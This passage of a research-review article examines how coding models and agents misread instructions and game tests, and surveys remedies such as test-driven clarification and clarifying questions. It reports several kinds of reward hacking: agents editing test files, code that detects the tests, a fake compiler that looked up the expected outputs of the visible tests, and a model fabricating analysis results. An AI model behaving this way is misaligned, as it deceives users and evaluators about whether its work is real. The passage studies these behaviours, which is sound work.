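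A few of the SWE-bench passes could come from faulty tasks. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to change the tests, then removed the tasks whose changed tests the original solution or an unchanged program could pass. This excluded 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. Such errors would have to be far more common among the remaining tasks to explain pass rates above 50%.

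Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing them but wrote code that recognized a test or behaved differently when the test called it again. Editing the tests overrides an explicit instruction, as CodeGen-Mono did with "as a string", but here the cause was probably the prospect of passing rather than a familiar line of code. The other methods also violate the description while following only the letter of the ban, so an agent can override one instruction and follow another too literally.

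Agents exploit tests on solvable tasks too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code expected answers or edit the test files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's current Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model, both engaged in explicit reward hacking. Google's Gemini CLI also showed misaligned behaviour.

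Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on larger jobs in *SpecBench* by asking agents to build 30 complete systems, from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that used the same features in combination, though the written description required the combinations to work. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

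In the most blatant case, an agent that had to write a compiler instead wrote a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of these tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software, which was separate from the model, kept the fake because it had the higher visible score.

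Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces that worked alone but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and a lack of ability probably explains part of the gap.

In the Codex paper, letting agents see tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9. The agents had therefore been able to do much better, and their original result looks like a failure to use an existing ability. The compiler result doesn't look like the same failure, because the same kind of change raised the gap by 25 points, which suggests that the agents found the combined requirements hard to meet at all.

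### Do stronger models exploit tests more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher cheating rates, except among the Claude models, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger models showing smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest still had a gap. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

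These results may be compatible, because greater capability could lower the rate of exploitation on tasks a model can do and raise it on tasks it can't. On a solvable task, a stronger model can find the honest solution more easily, so it has less to gain from a shortcut. An impossible task can't be passed honestly, so the extra ability can raise the model's score only through better exploits.

In SpecBench, large gaps were more common in bigger systems, which fits this explanation. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. The largest gap was 21 points on systems with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

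Differences in training may affect specification gaming more than differences in capability do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, such as skipping a check or copying an answer from a file meant for the grader. The models exploited shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. Later training relied mainly on example responses for V3 and on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero.

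The comparison between the DeepSeek models is useful because they are the same size, but the sample was small. If Thaman counted every task in each sequence separately, the two rates would correspond to 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks. That is still a large difference, but reinforcement learning was not the only difference in how the two models were trained. Thaman also reports that models with rates near zero exploited harder versions of the tasks more often.

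*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons like these. The models differ in training, design and prompts, and the tasks differ between studies. The same caution applies to the two CodeGen models, although they shared the same kind of training data and the same objective.

The problem persists in more recent models. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted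 as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable, but the difference shows how much exploits can inflate a measure of ability.

### Signs that a model can tell what the user wants

Recent agents provide better evidence than Codex or CodeGen did for the second condition of misalignment, which requires only that the model be capable of telling what the user wants. METR reported in 2025 that models showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. Such answers are good evidence of this capability, though they don't prove that a model took the user's wishes into account while it worked.

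An experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives evidence from behaviour. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, they offered models a way to stop and ask for human help if they found an error in the task. These were some of the cheating rates, in per cent:

| Prompt | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54 | 49 | 50 |
| Looser instructions | 66 | – | 55 |
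| Strict instructions and a way to stop | 9 | 12 | much smaller reduction |

GPT-5 and o3 could often recognize that something was wrong and respond as the user would prefer, so they seem to meet both conditions on many of these tasks. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.1, since it mostly continued to cheat.

A model's written reasoning can be harder to interpret. Thaman found an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of cases, but the models often described it as ordinary problem-solving. One model made up the results of an analysis and described this as prioritizing a valid submission in the time available. This shows that the shortcut wasn't accidental, but not that the model recognized that the user would reject it.

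The effect of instructions varied widely between experiments. The comment telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to implement the description and leave the tests alone. When the prompt also told them to stop and explain any faulty test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. In a comparison that MIRI cites, however, asking a model to use only methods the designer probably intended did not help. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with this request, though the increase could be chance if there were few runs.

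A more literal model may sometimes be safer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors. It cheated so rarely on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 examples to classify. GPT-4.1 was also less capable than GPT-5 and lacked its reasoning training, so literalness may not be the cause. But the user in these tasks had written exactly what the model should do, and a model that followed those instructions literally would not have cheated.

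## Methods for recovering what the user meant

Users seldom write down everything a program should do, and a model can ignore part of what they do write. These problems need different remedies. A request to write today's date to the log file leaves out what should happen to the old entries, so the model has to guess or ask. The prompt in "Reverse digits" already contains "as a string", so the user has nothing to add, and the remedy is to check the code against the prompt.

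### Splitting the task into turns

The simplest method is for the user to give the instructions one at a time, as in the Multi-Turn Programming Benchmark. Nijkamp and colleagues expected this to help because the model deals with only part of the specification at once. They compared it with a single prompt that contained all the same instructions:

| CodeGen-Mono | Pass rate, one prompt (%) | Pass rate, several turns (%) | Perplexity, one prompt | Perplexity, several turns |
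|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 5.75 | 16.98 | 13.92 | 10.09 |
| 2.7B | 25.43 | 38.72 | 11.67 | 8.90 |
| 6.1B | 28.48 | 43.52 | 10.58 | 8.18 |
| 16.1B | 38.74 | 47.34 | 10.25 | 8.05 |

With several turns, the 2.7B model did as well as the 16.1B model did with one prompt. But the benefit depended on difficulty. On easy problems (average pass rate above 70%), splitting the task changed the two largest models' results by only 0.19 and −0.25 percentage points.

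The perplexity figures, which Nijkamp and colleagues again treat as a sign of understanding, are weaker evidence. Their printed formula for the single prompt includes the probabilities of both the prompt's and the program's tokens, but divides by the number of prompt tokens alone. The formula for several turns includes only the prompt's tokens. If they calculated the figures this way, the single prompt would have a higher perplexity even if its instructions were equally predictable.

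Both "literal" failures occurred in multi-turn prompts, so splitting the task did not prevent an instruction from being overridden or a keyword from being taken in the wrong sense. Splitting may have contributed to the integer error. When the larger model wrote `num = 100`, it had not yet received the instruction to go through each character in `num`. A single prompt would have given it both instructions before it wrote any code. This could be tested by running "Reverse digits" as a single prompt and over several turns, then counting how often the model puts the number in quotation marks.

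A real user could also notice the missing quotation marks after the first turn and correct them before going on, which the benchmark doesn't allow. Splitting the task gives the user more chances to catch an overly literal reading, but it doesn't tell the model anything new about the program's purpose.

### Tests as statements of intent

A test states part of the intent in a form that a computer can check. Few people want to write enough tests to rule out every wrong program. TiCoder, a system developed largely at Microsoft Research, has the model write the tests and asks the user only to judge them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe these steps:

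1. The user supplies a description and the first line of a function.
2. The model writes many candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. TiCoder shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer, then chooses another test.
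5. The user receives the approved tests and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists, which doesn't specify whether duplicates should stay in the result. The user settles this by rejecting one test whose output contains duplicates.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts the programs that pass it (p) and the programs that fail it (f), then computes min(p, f) / max(p, f). A score of 1 means an even split, so either answer from the user removes half the programs.

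Suppose a model writes 100 programs for "Reverse digits", of which 60 store an integer and 40 a string. A test that the program prints 1 for the input 100 would expose the mistake, because the integer programs crash. But TiCoder ignores crashing programs when it scores a test, since a crash may mean that the input was unsuitable. It would count 40 passes and no failures, give the test a score of 0, and be unlikely to show it to the user.

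A test that `num` equals `"100"` after the first turn works better. The integer programs fail this test without crashing, because Python treats 100 and "100" as unequal. It scores 40/60, or 0.67, and one answer from the user removes all 60 faulty programs. TiCoder as described tests whole functions, so it would need a small extension to check a variable partway through a program. Even without this test, the final ranking should put the crashing programs near the bottom, because they pass hardly any tests.

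Tests can also catch the other two faults. A test of the printed output would reject the uncalled function in "Matrix condition number". A test that starts with a log file containing old entries would show whether a program keeps or erases them, but only if the model generates such a test.

The method also needs at least one of the generated programs to be correct. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier account of TiCoder, notes that the final set is always a subset of the original programs and can be empty. If a model uses a string in 8% of its programs, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include one that does, but at 0.1% the chance is only about 10%.

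Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether TiCoder helps people by asking 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, to find the correct program among five suggestions. Without TiCoder, the programmers succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as pass or fail, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

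In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A single wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

Larger experiments used a simulated user who always answered correctly. On the MBPP problems, a CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters improved from 14.85% to 28.62% after one pass-or-fail question and to 53.67% after five. At least one of its 100 programs was correct for 69.55% of the problems, which is the highest score possible by selecting among them. Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of about 46 percentage points when the user supplies outputs for up to five tests, but the results they list for seven models on two benchmarks give an average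 gain of about 33.5 points.

TiCoder was also compared with putting the tests in the prompt. With all of a problem's tests in the prompt, a version of GPT-4 solved 80.88% of the MBPP problems and 70.39% of the HumanEval problems. With no tests in the prompt and one TiCoder question, it solved 81.56% and 76.10%. The model can override a test in the prompt, as it can any other instruction, but running the test rules out any program that fails it. Running the test is therefore the better remedy for an error like the one with "as a string".

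### Clarifying questions

A model can also ask the user in plain English. To decide when to ask, *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) samples several programs for a request and runs them on generated inputs. If the outputs are all the same, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, the model compares the programs, works out what the request left open, and asks about it. For a request to sort a list, for example, it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending. It then adds the answers to the request and writes a new program.

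On MBPP, the system flagged 140 of 427 requests as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered them, and GPT-4's pass rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The participants could see test cases while answering, so they always had a good source for the right answer, whereas a real user may not have thought about the question.

ClarifyGPT suits ambiguous requests. It could ask whether "return" means the program should print its answer, or whether to keep the old entries in the log file. It is less suited to cases where the model overrides an explicit instruction. If the user specifies that `num` should be a string but every sampled program stores an integer, the programs all crash and none disagree, so ClarifyGPT could treat the request as clear. If only some store an integer, it may ask whether `num` should be a string, even though the user has already said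 so. Mu and colleagues exclude base models such as CodeGen because the method requires a model that can follow instructions and ask questions.

A code model can ask clarifying questions itself, without a separate system. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes training a model to do this, assuming that users answer correctly. Current coding agents can also ask questions, but they often miss the ones that matter. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested agents on 419 underspecified tasks from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which lists the questions each task calls for, and on 80 fully specified tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the listed questions when it decided for itself.

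CONTRA, their own method, starts with a long list of possible questions and two plausible answers to each. It removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two groups give different outputs for some input, with at least two programs in each group agreeing. It then asks up to five questions, taking earlier answers into account. These were the averages over four agents, in per cent:

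| Method | Questions asked that were on the list | Listed questions that it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 41.6 | 19.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 |

About five out of six of ClarifyGPT's questions were unnecessary by the benchmark's standard. Programs can disagree because one of them has a bug, even when the request is clear. The standard is somewhat strict, since it also counts a sensible question as unnecessary if the benchmark's creators didn't list it.

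Better questions improved the code only slightly. Compared with letting the agent decide when to ask, CONTRA raised the pass rate from 56.10% to 57.32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 62.50% to 64.63% with GPT-5.5. The percentages suggest there were probably 328 tasks, which would make the gains four and seven tasks, small enough that they could be due to chance. The models may often have guessed the right answer without asking, or failed to write correct code after learning it.

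Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found a larger benefit when an agent lacked important information. They removed details from 250 real software issues and let a question-writing model consult a simulated user, who had the full issue, before a separate agent began work. The success rates were these:

| What the agent received | Questions per task | Tasks solved (%) |
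|---|---|---|
| Incomplete issue only | 0 | 22.4 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6 |
| Answers to a specially trained model's questions | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| Full issue | – | 41.6 |

The trained model has only 8 billion parameters. It beat GPT-5 by three tasks, so the main improvement is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had rewarded it for asking useful, non-repetitive questions that a user could be expected to answer. Users can usually supply an error message or a Python version, but not the internal state of a cache manager.

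Leaving out the reward for answerable questions reduced the success rate to 24.4%, barely above the rate without any questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to the clutter that unanswerable questions add to the agent's context. Even with the full training, the complete issue contained answers to only about 37% of the questions, though a real user might know more than what is in the issue.

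Agents also interrupt users with questions when their requests are already complete. In another test by Fang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent software OpenHands ran on the same Qwen model. Claude Code asked at least one question on 5% of the fully specified tasks, and OpenHands on 32.5%.

An agent could instead make its own choices and list them afterwards. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code add-on that does this. In one example, a user asked for support for the Brotli compression format. The agent added it but also advertised support for every other format the underlying library could handle. The add-on flagged this choice and ran a test to show how the alternative would behave.

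Across 40 small tasks, the add-on listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own report. This approach avoids interrupting the user, but the user has to read the list, and the list comes too late to prevent actions such as erasing a file.

### Choosing the program that best explains the request

Pragmatic reranking is meant to recover the user's intent without asking for more information. The code model writes several candidate programs. For each one, a model estimates how likely a user who wanted that program would be to make this request. The system multiplies this estimate by the program's initial probability and returns the program with the highest score. This is the pragmatic listener's calculation in the Rational Speech Acts framework.

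Suppose that 62% of the candidates for "Reverse digits" store an integer and 38% a string. A user who wants a string might include "as a string" in one request out of five, and a user who wants an integer in one out of a thousand. The scores are

- integer: 0.62 × 0.001 = 0.00062
- string: 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076

The string therefore gets more than 99% of the total. The phrase counts twice in this calculation, because it also influenced which candidates the model wrote. Counting it twice could help with a model that gives instructions too little weight.

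The result depends on estimates from a model that has its own weaknesses. A model trained on many inaccurate comments might estimate a one-in-eight chance that a user who wants an integer would write "as a string". The integer program would then score 0.0775 and be wrongly chosen.

When the user writes "return", the method could reinforce the mistake. Someone who wants a function is quite likely to use that word, while someone who wants printed output would more naturally write "print", so a function fits the last instruction better. To find the intended program, the system would have to consider the whole conversation, since someone who wanted a function would probably have asked for one earlier.

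When a system checks an over-literal reading against other requests the user could have made, the result depends on which requests it considers. Suppose a user asks a system to write today's date to a log file. A user who wanted to erase the old entries might have written "replace the contents", which is a reason to keep them. But a user who wanted to keep them might have written "add today's date", which is a reason to erase them. If the two alternatives are equally natural, the wording doesn't show what the user meant, and the system has to rely on the general knowledge that people usually keep their logs.

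Systems can also rerank programs by agreement. As Fakhoury and colleagues describe it, CodeT favours programs that pass many generated tests and tests that many programs pass. This can filter out isolated bugs, but it may select a misreading that most of the programs share. Fakhoury and colleagues object that such a method gives users no more reason to trust the code, because the users have not confirmed what the code should do. The same objection applies to pragmatic reranking.

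### Training on reworded prompts

The methods above leave the model unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, instead trained CodeGen-Mono models to depend less on incidental details of a prompt. They took ordinary code files and made altered copies of some of them, with typing errors, synonyms, new variable names or different layouts. The training combined several objectives:

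- The model learned to predict the original files as usual.
- It also learned to predict the altered copies, except for unnatural additions such as typing errors, so that it would cope with them without learning to write them.
- A penalty applied when its predictions for the same unaltered token differed between the two copies.
- A similar penalty applied when hiding some of the function and variable names changed its predictions.

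Zhang and colleagues tested the models with the alterations from ReCode, the benchmark that showed how sensitive CodeGen was to wording. A problem counted as solved only if the model solved all ten altered versions. The average pass rate across three model sizes and four kinds of alteration was 21.74%, compared with 14.79% for models given the same extra training on unaltered files.

Most of this gain has little to do with understanding requests. Changes to the syntax of existing code, such as renamed variables, accounted for a gain of 17.94 percentage points. The gain was 5.68 points for changes in layout, 3.29 for reworded descriptions and 0.88 for altered function names. The results for descriptions with the 6-billion-parameter model, in per cent, show how much came from extra training of any kind:

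| Training | Original descriptions | All ten altered descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.96 | 12.83 |
| Extra training on unaltered files | 40.07 | 20.21 |
| CodeFort | 37.91 | 23.13 |

Ordinary extra training produced most of the improvement on altered descriptions. CodeFort added 2.92 points on these but lost 2.16 on the originals. Zhang and colleagues used the same alterations for training and testing, so the results don't show how well the models would handle other kinds of rewording.

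This training could reduce wrong-sense errors if it teaches a model that different verbs can mean the same thing. It is less likely to help with an overridden instruction, where the model needs to follow the wording more closely, and it can't supply a requirement that the user left out. It could do harm if the altered descriptions don't mean exactly the same thing as the originals, as when "set" replaces "list".
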